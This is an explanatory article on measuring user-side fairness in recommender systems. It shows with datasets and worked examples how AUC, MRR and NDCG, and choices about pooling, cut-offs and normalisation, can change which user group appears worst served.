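# User-side fairness metrics in recommender systems: AUC, MRR, NDCG and measures of disparity between user groups

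## How recommendations are scored and who the user groups are

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large stock of films, songs, news articles or job adverts, the few items that a particular person is likely to want. User-side fairness, which many papers call consumer fairness, concerns whether the system works about as well for one kind of person as for another. To measure it, researchers usually sort users into groups by a sensitive attribute, such as gender, age or country. Then they compute a quality score for each user and average the scores within each group. These averages are the group scores, and the difference between two of them is the gap. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) cites findings from film and music recommendation in which women and older users got worse results.

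Three quality scores recur in this research. AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that the recommender ranks an item the user liked above an item the user did not like. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) is the average over users of 1 divided by the rank of the first liked item. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives each liked item credit that shrinks further down the ranking, then divides the total by the credit a perfect ranking would get. All three are calculated from the ranks of the items a user liked, which nearly always come from an offline test.

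### The offline test

Most research on recommender fairness relies on offline tests, as Rampisela (2025) notes in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*. An offline test needs only a log of past behaviour, whereas testing a recommender on live users or recruiting people to try a prototype in a laboratory takes time and money.

The log records who rated, clicked, played or applied for what, and usually when. The researcher splits it into a training part, from which the recommender learns people's tastes, and a test part, which stays hidden from the recommender. The researcher may also set aside a validation part to choose between versions of the model. Whatever a user chose in the test part counts as a liked item for that user (papers also say "relevant" or "positive" item). For each user, the recommender ranks a set of items, called the candidate list, and the researcher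 computes a score from the ranks of the liked items. Many metrics count only the first k places. This cut-off k is usually between 1 and 20, because a screen has room for only a few items.

The news benchmark *MIND* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this procedure with a sample of a million Microsoft News users who clicked at least five articles over six weeks in autumn 2019. Each example in the data is one visit to the homepage. The articles displayed are the candidate list, and each is labeled as clicked or not clicked. Examples from the sixth week are used for testing. Those from the fifth week are used for training, except for the last day, which is used for validation. The user's click history comes from the weeks before each example.

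Small decisions in this procedure, such as where to cut the log, can shift the scores. A researcher can hide a random selection of users' choices or everything after a certain date. Rampisela reports that recent work favours one cut-off date for all users, because with other splits the model may learn from events that happened after the ones it is predicting. Using a single date makes the test smaller. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025), a study of film, music and job recommendation, started with about 6,000 users of the film site MovieLens, and 620 remained for testing after the date cut and other filters.

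The candidate list matters at least as much. *Do you MIND?* (2023) points out that the MIND paper does not explain how Microsoft chose the articles on display, and that a quarter of the lists in the large validation set hold ten items or fewer. In a list that short, every liked item lands in the top ten however badly the recommender ranks. A perhaps more serious problem for fairness is that a model tested on MIND only reorders what an earlier system selected, so the test would not reveal whether that system had offered one group of readers a poorer selection.

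Researchers can evaluate recommenders without giving them a ready-made list of candidates. Rampisela and colleagues did this with four language models because, they argued, sampling candidates inflates performance. They let the models name films, artists or job titles within broad limits, such as a range of release years, and then used text similarity to match the names against each user's held-out choices.

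Every offline test also relies on a log that records what people chose but omits most of what they would have enjoyed. The test treats an item without a recorded choice as not liked, so a good suggestion that the user never came across counts as a miss. Rampisela concludes that a low score does not necessarily mean that a model is ineffective. Similarly, a gap between groups may not reflect a real difference in recommendation quality if the log is less complete for one group than for another.

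### Why AUC, MRR and NDCG appear together

The choice of metrics is largely conventional. Wu and colleagues reported AUC, MRR, NDCG@5 and NDCG@10 for every model they ran on MIND, and justified the choice only by calling them "standard metrics" for evaluating recommendations. Later work used the same four. *Going Beyond Local* (2023), which proposes a news recommender, explicitly follows the MIND paper in using them, and also applies them to a Norwegian news dataset. The public competition on MIND used them too, and decided the final placing by AUC.

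A better reason to report several metrics is that they measure different parts of the list. AUC covers the whole list, MRR stops at the first liked item, and NDCG with a cut-off covers the top k. They can therefore disagree about which user group is better served, as they did in the original MIND results. Wu and colleagues compared users who appeared in the training data with users the models had never met. For LibFM, an older general-purpose method, AUC was higher for the familiar users (60.23 against 59.72, on a scale of 100), but MRR was higher for the new users (28.35 against 28.08), as were both NDCG figures. The differences are small, but a researcher who reported only AUC would have concluded that the new users were disadvantaged, while the other metrics suggest that the familiar users were.

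Two reports from the competition describe the averaging of AUC differently. *MIND News Recommendation Challenge 2020* describes an average over users, while *MIND News Recommendation Technical Report* describes an average over all visits. In the validation data, 179,383 user IDs occur once, roughly 50,000 twice, 16,000 three times and 10,000 more often. Averaging over visits gives more weight to users who appear more often, while averaging over users gives each person equal weight. For a group score, averaging over users is the natural choice because the score is used to make a claim about people.

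MIND, the benchmark that did much to spread these metrics, contains no demographic information. Each example consists of an anonymous ID, a time, a click history and a list of labelled articles. To measure how well recommendations serve women or older readers, researchers have to infer gender and age from behaviour or use other data.

### Users or items, groups or individuals

A recommender gives users suggestions and gives items exposure. Item-side fairness concerns whether items such as songs, sellers or films get a reasonable share of that exposure, perhaps in proportion to how many people would want them. The same person can be on either side. Someone searching a job site is a user, and fairness to that person means showing them suitable adverts. When a recruiter uses the site to search for staff, the applicant becomes an item, and a low ranking means fewer recruiters see the application.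 Fairness on one side does not ensure fairness on the other, and Wang and colleagues note that the two can conflict.

AUC, MRR and NDCG all measure how well a ranking suits the person who receives it, so comparing their values across users assesses user-side fairness. Equal quality is usually considered fair, but some researchers argue that paying members should get better recommendations than people on a free plan, in which case a gap between those two groups would be intended.

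Researchers can compare groups of users or individual users. Group fairness means that groups, such as women and men, get equally good recommendations on average. Individual fairness has two meanings in the literature. The stricter one is that similar people should receive similar treatment, but there is no agreed way to measure how similar two people are. Rampisela observes that most measures in use don't measure similarity and instead compute how much recommendation quality varies across all users.

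Inequality can be much greater between individual users than between groups. Rampisela and colleagues measured inequality in the scores of the language model GLM-4-9B on MovieLens with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same score. The index was 0.130 between twelve groups of users and 0.705 across individual users. The individual figure is probably high partly because the test data contain so little for each person. Only 37.7% of users had a liked film among the model's ten suggestions, and all the others scored zero. Even so, two groups can have the same average score while most people in both get no useful recommendations.

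Most work in the field still compares groups of users, because anti-discrimination law is framed in terms of groups and the comparison needs only a group label for each user.

### Where the groups come from

A user's group label mostly comes from a sign-up form. GroupLens, the research group at the University of Minnesota that runs MovieLens, first published a set of 100,000 ratings from 1997 and 1998 with each user's age, gender, occupation and postcode, after removing everyone whose details were incomplete. Researchers on user-side fairness most often use MovieLens-1M, which has about a million ratings from some 6,000 people. Its users volunteered their details, which nobody checked, and gender is recorded as M or F. GroupLens stopped including demographic information with the 10-million-rating release.

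For music, researchers use logs from the listening service Last.fm. UPF (2010), the Pompeu Fabra university in Barcelona, released one such log with a profile file in which gender is "m", "f" or empty, and age and country may also be empty. According to DDMAL's *The Music Listening Histories Dataset (MLHD)*, from a laboratory at McGill University, Last.fm asks for year of birth, gender and country at registration, and listeners can decline to answer. That dataset gives listeners' ages at the time of collection, around 2013 and 2014, so a song someone played years earlier is paired with their later age. JKU's *LFM-2b Dataset*, a log of some two billion plays with country, age and gender, is no longer available for download because of licence issues, so new researchers cannot repeat the studies that used it.

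Unequal recommendations would do the most harm when they are for jobs, but job datasets have the most limited labels for user groups. The JobRec dataset contains 1.6 million applications from 321,000 people. Rampisela and colleagues grouped these applicants by degree, field of study and years of experience, none of which discrimination law usually protects.

Binary gender fields are common well beyond these datasets. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021. Of the 73 that used a gender variable, 62 treated gender as binary, and none offered a category that affirmed non-binary identities. Any extra labels were of the type "unisex" or "other". In 53 of the 73 papers, the gender data came from what people had stated about themselves, which Pinney and colleagues consider the most ethical source. But a form with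 only two options misgenders some of the people who answer it honestly. When choosing a formula, they advise avoiding methods that cannot handle a third gender, even if the data have only two.

Rampisela and colleagues removed Last.fm users without a gender, age or country, along with minors and anyone listed as over 100. Removing unlabelled users is normal and hard to avoid, since they belong to no group. But the group scores then describe only people who were willing to state their gender, and whether the others are served better or worse remains unknown.

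Finally the researcher decides where to draw the lines. Rampisela and colleagues put ages into three bands (18 to 24, 25 to 49, and 50 or over), reduced occupation to working and not working, and merged countries into continents. They then crossed the attributes to form intersectional groups, such as women of 50 or over who are not working. The groups shrink quickly:

| Dataset | Attributes (number of groups) | Test users | Intersectional groups | Smallest, median and largest group |
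|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | gender (2), age (3), occupation (2) | 620 | 12 | 2, 31, 279 |
| JobRec | degree (3), experience (3), field of study (6) | 523 | 36 | 1, 7, 70 |
| LFM-1B (Last.fm) | gender (2), age (3), continent (5) | 16,611 | 29 | 1, 59, 4,260 |

In a group of two, each person's score makes up half of the group's average. On JobRec, half of the groups have seven members or fewer, so a large gap between groups may be due to a couple of applicants whose next job title happened to be easy to predict.

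### Three invented groups

Real data mix all these complications together, so it helps to have a case without them. Suppose that every user has a candidate list of 50 items and exactly one liked item among them. Nobody's data are missing, and the groups are large enough for chance to play no part. The recommender produces these ranks:

| Group | Rank of the liked item |
|---|---|
| A | rank 1 for 35% of users, rank 50 for the other 65% |
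| B | rank 3 for everyone |
| C | rank 1 for half of the users, rank 30 for the other half |

About a third of the people in group A see what they want at once, and the rest would have to scroll to the bottom. Everyone in group B gets a list that is neither perfect nor bad. Group C has more immediate successes than A and less extreme failures, though many people would not look as far as rank 30. Which of the three groups does this recommender serve worst?

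## AUC gaps: separating liked items from the rest

Judged by AUC, this recommender serves group A worst, by a wide margin. A user's AUC is the share of pairs, each matching an item the user liked with one they did not like from the same candidate list, in which the liked item ranks higher. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020), a study of fairness in scoring systems such as credit scores, uses a definition that counts a tie as half a pair.

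Suppose a user's liked items are at ranks 3 and 5 in a list of ten. Pairing each liked item with each of the eight others gives 16 pairs. The liked item ranks higher in 11 of them, six for the item at rank 3 and five for the item at rank 5, so AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and the curve is the ROC curve. It plots the share of liked items passed so far against the share of other items passed so far, going down the list. The area under it equals the share of pairs in which the liked item ranks higher.

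With a single liked item the arithmetic is shorter. If the list has n items and the liked item is at rank r, there are n − 1 pairs. The other item is higher in r − 1 of them and lower in the remaining n − r, so

AUC = (n − r) / (n − 1).

Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, gives the same formula. The score is 1 if the liked item is at the top and 0 if it is at the bottom. A random ordering puts the item at rank (n + 1)/2 on average, which gives a score of 0.5. For the three invented groups, with 50 candidates each, the results are:

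| Group | Average rank of the liked item | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32.85 | 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.350 |
| B | 3 | 47/49 = 0.959 |
| C | 15.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20/49 = 0.704 |

Group A's AUC is below 0.5, the average for a shuffled list. Yet 35% of its members find what they want in first place, compared with 2% if the list were shuffled.

### Every place counts the same

When a list of n items contains one liked item, each place that item moves up adds 1/(n − 1) to AUC. In a list of 50, moving it from rank 40 to rank 30 adds 10/49, or about 0.204, and so does moving it from rank 11 to rank 1. Someone who looks at only the first ten results would notice only the move from 11 to 1.

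When everyone has one liked item and an equally long list, a group's AUC depends only on the average rank of the liked item. The gap between two groups is the difference between their average ranks divided by n − 1. With 50 candidates, a gap of 0.1 is a difference of about five places in average rank, but it does not show where in the list those places are. If a model change moves the liked items at rank 30 in group C up to rank 20, the group's AUC rises from 0.704 to 0.806 and its gap to group B shrinks from 0.255 to 0.153, but nobody in group C sees a difference on a screen that shows ten items.

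Equal AUCs can also hide differences at the top of the list. If half the users in a group D have their liked item at rank 15 and half at rank 16, the group's average rank is 15.5 and its AUC is 0.704, the same as group C's. Yet half of group C gets the right item first, while nobody in group D gets it in the top ten. Vogel and colleagues construct a similar case in which two groups of borrowers have equal AUCs, but a bank that lends only to the highest scorers would accept very different shares of the creditworthy applicants in each.

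The size of a gap also depends on the length of the list. *Supercharging Recommender Systems using Taxonomies for Learning User Purchase Behavior* (2012) uses a catalogue of over a million products and points out that a purchased item at rank 10,000 still has an AUC of about 0.99. At rank 100 it would be 0.9999. If one group's liked items were at rank 100 and another's at rank 10,000, the gap would be 0.0099, which most readers of a results table would dismiss. When lists differ in length, as in MIND, that difference alone can also create a gap. An item at rank 3 has an AUC of 0.959 in a list of 50 and 0.5 in a list of five.

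Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) used *FAIRREC*, a tool for finding badly served user groups, to test models in nearly the same set-up as the invented groups, with one liked item and 49 random items that the user had never interacted with. They split the 6,040 MovieLens users by gender, age and occupation into up to 294 groups and compared the best-served group with the worst-served. For DeepFM, a neural network that predicts clicks, the AUC gap was 0.234, or eleven to twelve places in average rank on a list of 50. But the groups average only about 20 members, so part of that gap is probably chance. With a method that skips the smaller groups, the gap for the same model was 0.067, or about three places.

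### Per-user and pooled AUC

In all of these examples, a user's liked item is compared only with other items on the same user's list. Averaging the results over users gives per-user AUC. *BPR* (2012), which introduced a popular way of training recommenders, evaluates them with this metric, hiding one item per user.

Pooled AUC, or global AUC, uses the model's predicted scores, such as click probabilities, to compare every liked item with every item that was not liked, including items from different users. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2017) notes that the result mixes the order of items within each user's list with the order between users.

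Suppose the model scores Ana's liked item 0.9 and her other item 0.8, and Ben's liked item 0.3 and his other item 0.2. Each user's liked item ranks first, so the per-user AUC is 1 for both. Pooling the two users' items gives four pairs of a liked item and another item. Three are in the right order, but Ben's liked item scores below Ana's other item, so pooled AUC is 0.75 even though both lists are ordered perfectly.

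As the number of users grows, pooled AUC depends less on how items rank within each user's own list. If N users have one liked item each and equally long lists, only one in N pairs of a liked and a non-liked item comes from the same list. With 620 users, 619 of every 620 pairs compare one user's item with another user's.

Pooled AUC and per-user AUC can differ a lot on real data. *All-domain Moveline Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2024) reports a pooled AUC of 0.7694 for its model on industrial data, but a per-user AUC of only 0.6867. Among the older models in the same comparison, Deep Interest Network beat Wide&Deep by 0.0194 on pooled AUC but by only 0.0011 on per-user AUC. Most of its advantage probably came from predicting which users click a lot rather than from ordering each user's items better.

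Pooling can create an AUC gap between groups that are served equally well. Suppose Ana and Ben form one group and Cat and Dev another, and the model ranks each person's liked item above their other item. Cat's liked and other items score 0.9 and 0.2, and Dev's score 0.8 and 0.3, so their group's pooled AUC is 1. Ana and Ben's is 0.75, because the model expects Ana to click far more often than Ben and scores Ana's other item above Ben's liked one.

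Pooled AUC can also hide bad rankings. Suppose Eve liked nine of her ten items, Finn liked one of his ten, and the model orders both lists exactly backwards. Eve's one unwanted item is at the top of her list and Finn's one liked item is at the bottom of his, so each has a per-user AUC of 0. But because Eve clicks on nearly everything, the model scores all of her items above all of Finn's. Their ten liked items and ten others make 100 pairs, and the liked item scores higher only in the 81 that pair one of Eve's nine liked items with one of Finn's nine others. Their pooled AUC is therefore 0.81, higher than that of Ana and Ben, who have perfect lists.

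*Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2017) reports that models with a better pooled AUC in testing sometimes did worse in production at Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Zhu and colleagues attributed this partly to users who never click on any ad. These users add only unclicked items to the pool, and any of those items with a high predicted score ranks above other users' clicked items. The team therefore computed AUC separately for each user and ad position, then averaged the results. They called this Group AUC, or GAUC, a confusing name here because each "group" is one user's data at one ad position, not a demographic group such as gender or age.

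GAUC averages AUC across users, weighting each user by the number of ads they saw or clicked. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting what people do after clicking an ad, weights by clicks and describes the result as closer to online performance than pooled AUC. An advertising business has good reason to give heavy users more weight, but this is a problem in a group score, as it is when MIND scores are averaged over visits. If one user saw 90 ads and has an AUC of 0.9, and another saw 10 and has an AUC of 0.5, the weighted average is 0.86 and the plain average is 0.70. A group with a few well-served heavy users and many poorly served occasional ones could therefore score well.

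*MMBee* (2024), a recommender for live streaming, reports both the weighted and the plain average of per-user AUC, and calls the plain average UAUC. *Deep Interest Network* weights each user's AUC by the number of ads they saw, but calls the result AUC. A column headed "AUC" can therefore contain the AUC pooled across all users, the weighted average or the plain average, so readers comparing user groups have to check the formula.

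### Users for whom AUC is undefined

Computing a user's AUC requires at least one liked item and one other item. A user who clicked on everything or nothing has no such pair and therefore no score. *SAILRec* (2026), a recommender built on a language model, leaves these users out of its per-user average, as do Zhu and colleagues.

AUC can't be computed for users who clicked on nothing, so they are left out of the group average. This can hide poor recommendations, because people who are offered nothing of interest tend to click on nothing. Suppose a test has 100 women and 100 men, and 60 of the women and 20 of the men click on nothing. If the remaining 40 women and 80 men both average 0.70, the AUC gap is zero. The excluded women may have had poor lists, or they may just have been in a hurry. AUC can't distinguish the two, so researchers should report the share of excluded users in each group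 beside the group scores.

Pooled AUC keeps these users because it can compare their unclicked items with other people's clicked ones, but it has the problems described above. A test like that of Guo and colleagues, which adds random items to one known choice per user, gives every included user a defined score but excludes people without a recorded choice.

### Subgroup and cross-group AUC

Researchers who study classifiers and risk scores have split pooled AUC into parts to find out which comparisons go wrong. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, worked on software at Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity. They wanted to know whether comments that mention, say, gay people receive unfairly high scores. For each such subgroup of comments they computed three AUCs, using the rest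 of the data as a "background". Translated to recommendation, where the model should give liked items high scores, they are:

| Measure | Liked items come from | Other items come from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | Poor ordering within the group's own data |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | everyone else | the group | Scores for the group's other items are too high |
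| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | everyone else | Scores for the group's liked items are too low |

In one of their simulations, the classifier separates toxic from harmless comments perfectly within the subgroup but scores all of the subgroup's comments too high, so subgroup AUC is 1.0 and BPSN AUC is 0.76. An early version of the real classifier had the same fault. On a test set of simple artificial sentences, its subgroup AUC for the word "homosexual" was 0.98, but its BPSN AUC was 0.43. It could tell toxic sentences with that word from harmless ones, but it often scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other people. After further training, BPSN AUC for the word rose to 0.91.

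Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, compare groups using the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, which is the probability that a positive case from one group outranks a negative case from the other. They trained a model on data about criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and treated people who did not reoffend as positive cases. Within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white defendants (0.701), but the cross-group figures favoured white defendants. A Black person who did not reoffend outranked a white person who committed a violent offence 60.4% of the time, while a white person who did not reoffend outranked a Black person who committed a violent offence 81.3% of the time. In heart disease data, the within-group AUCs for women and men were both 0.768, but the cross-group AUCs were 0.737 and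 0.795.

Kallus and Zhou prove that pooled AUC is a weighted average of all the within-group and cross-group AUCs. The AUC that compares group a's positives with group b's negatives has a weight equal to a's share of all positives times b's share of all negatives, where a and b can be the same group. If Ana and Ben are each treated as a group of one, the two within-group AUCs are 1. The cross-group AUC is 1 for Ana's liked item against Ben's other item and 0 for Ben's liked item against Ana's other item. Each of the four AUCs has weight 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the pooled AUC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75.

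Equal cross-group AUCs do not guarantee fairness either. In *Minimax AUC Fairness*, Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) give an example in which the cross-group AUCs match but the within-group AUCs do not. They also describe a hiring tool for which both kinds match across genders. Qualified applicants outrank unqualified applicants of their own gender 80% of the time, but those of the other gender only 60% of the time. If most applicants are men, qualified women are at a disadvantage because they are mostly compared with men. Yang and colleagues therefore want all four AUCs to be equal, and they train models to raise whichever is lowest. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) instead measures how far each of the four is from the overall AUC.

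It is debatable how much of this applies to recommender systems. Defendants and job applicants compete with each other, so it matters whether the score ranks a person from one group above a person from another, but Ana's films don't compete with Ben's. If a model gives all of Ben's items low scores but puts them in the right order, his list is perfect and only the cross-group AUC falls. A low cross-group AUC is therefore weak evidence that a group of users gets worse recommendations. Subgroup AUC has a similar problem because it pools all users within the group, as the example of Cat and Dev showed. The plain average of per-user AUCs is the better group score for user-side fairness.

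Cross-group AUC does matter if the system uses predicted scores to compare users. The hiring example applies directly when a recruiter searches a job site. Advertising is a less obvious case. The system that Zhu and colleagues built adjusts an advertiser's bid for each user by up to 40% in their main setting, depending on whether the user's predicted chance of buying is above or below the ad's average. If the model underestimated one group's interest in an ad, the system could lower the bids for that group, and its members might never see the ad.

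### When AUC is a good choice

AUC covers the whole list, so it distinguishes between a user whose liked item is at rank 11 and one whose item is at rank 50, while a top-ten score is zero for both. This helps when groups are small and hits are rare, as in the MovieLens test by Rampisela and colleagues, where most users had no liked film among their ten suggestions. AUC also requires no cut-off. Kallus and Zhou note that it does not depend on how common positives are, so a group does not score higher simply because its members like a larger share of the items. Rendle proves that the expected value of AUC stays the same when the liked item is ranked against a random sample of the catalogue instead of the whole catalogue.

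AUC suits click prediction particularly well. On Taobao, an ad's position depends on its predicted click rate multiplied by the advertiser's bid, so an ad well outside the model's top ten can still be shown if its bid is high enough. The order of items far down the ranking therefore matters too.

Fairness researchers have used AUC in two different ways. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that used it to compare news readers who had clicked on few articles with those who had clicked on many. It also cites work that uses AUC to test whether a classifier can guess users' gender from a model's internal data about them. In that test, an AUC of 0.5 is ideal, whereas for recommendation quality it is no better than chance.

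AUC gives every place in the ranking equal value, which is a serious drawback for a recommender that shows people only the first few items. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (2021) recommends metrics that concentrate on the top, because users will probably look only at the highest-ranked items. In an example from Rendle, two algorithms each rank 10,000 items for five users, who have one liked item each. One algorithm puts the liked item at rank 100 for every user and has an AUC of 0.990. The other puts it at ranks 2, 212, 743, 1,548 and 5,342 and has an AUC of 0.843. If these were two groups of users served by the same recommender, the second group's AUC would be 0.147 lower, even though it is the only group in which anyone finds a liked item in the top ten.

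## MRR and NDCG gaps: placing liked items near the top

The order of Rendle's two groups reverses under MRR, which favours the top of the list. MRR averages each user's reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of their first liked item (0.5 for second place, 0.1 for tenth). The five users with a liked item at rank 100 have an MRR of 0.010, while the five with ranks from 2 to 5,342 have an MRR of 0.101, nearly all of it from the user whose item is at rank 2.

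For the three invented groups, the results are:

| Group | Calculation | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 1/50 | 0.363 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/30 | 0.517 |

Group B now comes last by a small margin, although it had by far the highest AUC and everyone in it would find their item on the first screen. Whether this makes sense depends on the product. If a smart speaker plays one song and stops, a good song in third place is useless, and group A is better off than group B. On a page of ten film posters, the result is hard to defend because 65% of group A see nothing they want.

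### What first place is worth

Moving a user's highest-ranked liked item from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5 to their reciprocal rank, while moving it from rank 50 to rank 2 adds only 0.48. Moving it up to rank 2 from any lower position adds less than 0.5, so the move from rank 2 to rank 1 always adds more than all the earlier moves combined.

An MRR gap therefore mostly reflects differences in how often each group gets a liked item in first place, with some credit for ranks 2 and 3. If a share p of a group has a hit at rank 1, the group's MRR is at least p and at most (1 + p)/2, which it reaches if everyone else has a hit at rank 2. Nobody in Group B has a hit at rank 1, but hits at the next few ranks still bring its MRR to 0.333.

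Suppose engineers try to close an MRR gap by improving the lists of the badly served 65% of group A, so that each user's liked item rises from rank 50 to rank 10 and appears on the first screen. The group's MRR goes up by 0.052. Moving the liked item from rank 2 to rank 1 for one in ten of the group's users would raise it by almost as much, 0.05. MRR can therefore rise much more per user when engineers improve lists that are already good than when they repair bad ones.

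MRR is also unstable in small groups because reciprocal rank changes most near the top of the list. In a group of seven applicants, the median size in the JobRec test, MRR falls by 0.071 if one applicant's next job slips from rank 1 to rank 2.

Liked items after the first don't affect MRR. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, lists the scores for every possible ordering of five search results of which two are relevant. In the four orderings with a relevant result in first place, the reciprocal rank is always 1, while NDCG falls from 1.000 to 0.850 as the other relevant result moves from second place to last. MRR therefore suits a person who wants one good answer much better than a news reader who wants six articles. A group whose lists get worse after the first item can have the same MRR as a group whose lists stay good.

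Guo and colleagues assign a reciprocal rank of 0 to users with no liked item in the list. That is reasonable if the recommender left the liked item out, but a person who clicked on nothing gets a 0 however the list is ordered. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men clicked on nothing, and all 80 were left out of the AUC calculation. If everyone else has an average reciprocal rank of 0.40, counting the 80 as zeros produces an MRR of 0.16 for women and 0.32 for men. Leaving these users out may hide a real difference in how well the recommender serves the two groups, but counting them as zeros treats the whole difference in clicking as a difference in ranking quality.

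### From DCG to NDCG

NDCG starts from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which researchers first used for search engines. Each liked item earns a credit, which is 1 in the simplest version, and the credit shrinks with the logarithm of the item's rank:

DCG = sum over all ranks i of credit(i) / log2(i + 1)

The user with liked items at ranks 3 and 5, whose AUC was 0.69, has a DCG of 1/log2(4) + 1/log2(6) = 0.500 + 0.387 = 0.887. NDCG divides this by the DCG of the ideal ranking, which puts all the user's liked items at the top. Here the ideal DCG is 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so the user's NDCG is 0.887/1.631 = 0.544. A perfect list always scores 1.

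For a user with one liked item at rank r, the ideal DCG is 1, so NDCG is simply 1/log2(r + 1). It falls more slowly than the reciprocal rank:

| Rank of the only liked item | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.387 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.289 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.202 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.176 |

Moving from rank 2 to rank 1 is still the biggest single step, adding 0.369 to NDCG, but moving from rank 50 to rank 2 adds more, 0.455. Ranks far down the list therefore count for more in an NDCG gap than in an MRR gap. Moving from rank 50 to rank 10, for example, adds 0.113 to NDCG but only 0.080 to reciprocal rank. For the invented groups, NDCG over the whole list is 0.465 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.601 for C. Group A is the worst served, as on AUC, but the best served is now C rather than B.

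NDCG is a common choice for comparing user groups. In *Quantifying Fairness Disparities in Graph-Based Neural Network Recommender Systems for Protected Groups*, Chizari, Tajfar and colleagues use it for gender and age groups because it accounts for both the position and the relevance of the items in a list.

The logarithmic discount is less well justified than its wide use suggests. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, interpret the discount as the probability that a user looks at a given rank, and consider it unlikely that 1/log2(i + 1) matches that probability in real applications. According to Moffat, DCG originally gave full credit down to some rank b and divided by the base-b logarithm of the rank after that, and log2(i + 1) is the "Microsoft" version. With b set to 2 in the original formula, ranks 1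 and 2 both earn full credit and rank 3 earns 0.631. Group B then scores 0.631, group C 0.602 and group A 0.465. Although the recommendations are the same, switching from the Microsoft version to the original widens the gap between A and B from 0.035 to 0.166 and moves B ahead of C.

### Where to cut the list

In NDCG@k an item below rank k earns nothing, so the choice of k can decide which group looks worst served:

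| Group | NDCG@1 | NDCG@3 | NDCG@10 | NDCG, whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.465 |
| B | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.601 |

Group B scores zero at a cut-off of 1 or 2, and group A scores lowest at every cut-off from 3 upwards. Groups B and C have the same score at every cut-off from 3 to 29, although everyone in B finds a liked item in the top ten and half of C finds none. In NDCG@10, a hit at rank 1 counts twice as much as a hit at rank 3, so the hits in C make up for the misses.

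Without a cut-off, NDCG gives credit for items that users are unlikely to see. About a quarter of group A's whole-list score comes from the 65% of members whose liked item is at the bottom of the list, where it earns 0.176. Few people would scroll that far, so most of those users would get no benefit from the recommendation. A sensible k is the number of places people look at, but that may differ between groups. If one group mostly uses phones that show three items and another mostly uses desktop screens that show ten, no single k fits both.

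Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, argue that fairness matters at every position in the list because people pay more attention to higher positions. They compute NDCG at every cut-off from 1 to K for each gender or age group, and compare two groups by summing the squared differences. For groups B and C with K = 10, the sum is 0.5, all of it from the first two cut-offs, whereas NDCG@10 alone shows no gap. However, the sum weights every cut-off equally, and a large sum does not show which group is ahead. Group B is behind C at two cut-offs and level at the other eight, but it is behind group A at two and ahead at eight.

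### Dividing by the ideal ranking

Two users, Fay and Gus, get the same five recommendations, and each has one liked item among them, at rank 3. The log contains no other liked items for Fay but four more for Gus, which the recommender left out of the top five.

| User | Liked items in the test data | DCG@5 | Ideal DCG@5 | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gus | 5 | 0.50 | 2.95 | 0.17 |

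Their lists look equally useful because each has one hit, in third place, but Fay's NDCG is almost three times as high as Gus's. If one user group consists of people like Fay and another of people like Gus, the NDCG gap is 0.33 and the MRR gap is zero.

Gus's lower score can be defended. The recommender missed four of the five items he would have liked, while only one item was relevant to Fay. If the metric is meant to show how well the system uses what it could have offered each person, the system served Gus worse. Moffat objects that people do not know how many relevant items exist, so that number can hardly affect how useful they find a list. Dividing by the ideal DCG implies that a hit is worth more to users when good items are scarce, and that they somehow know about the scarcity.

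The number of liked items also depends partly on how the data is split. If all users share one cut-off date, those who were more active after it have more liked items in the test set. Fay may like as many things as Gus but have rated only one of them in the test period. Part of an NDCG gap between younger and older users, for example, can therefore come from how active each group was in that period. Researchers can check this by reporting the average number of liked test items per user beside each group's NDCG.

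### Graded or yes/no credit

With clicks, an item is either liked or not. With ratings, the researcher can either give more credit for higher ratings or choose a threshold and treat everything above it as equally liked.

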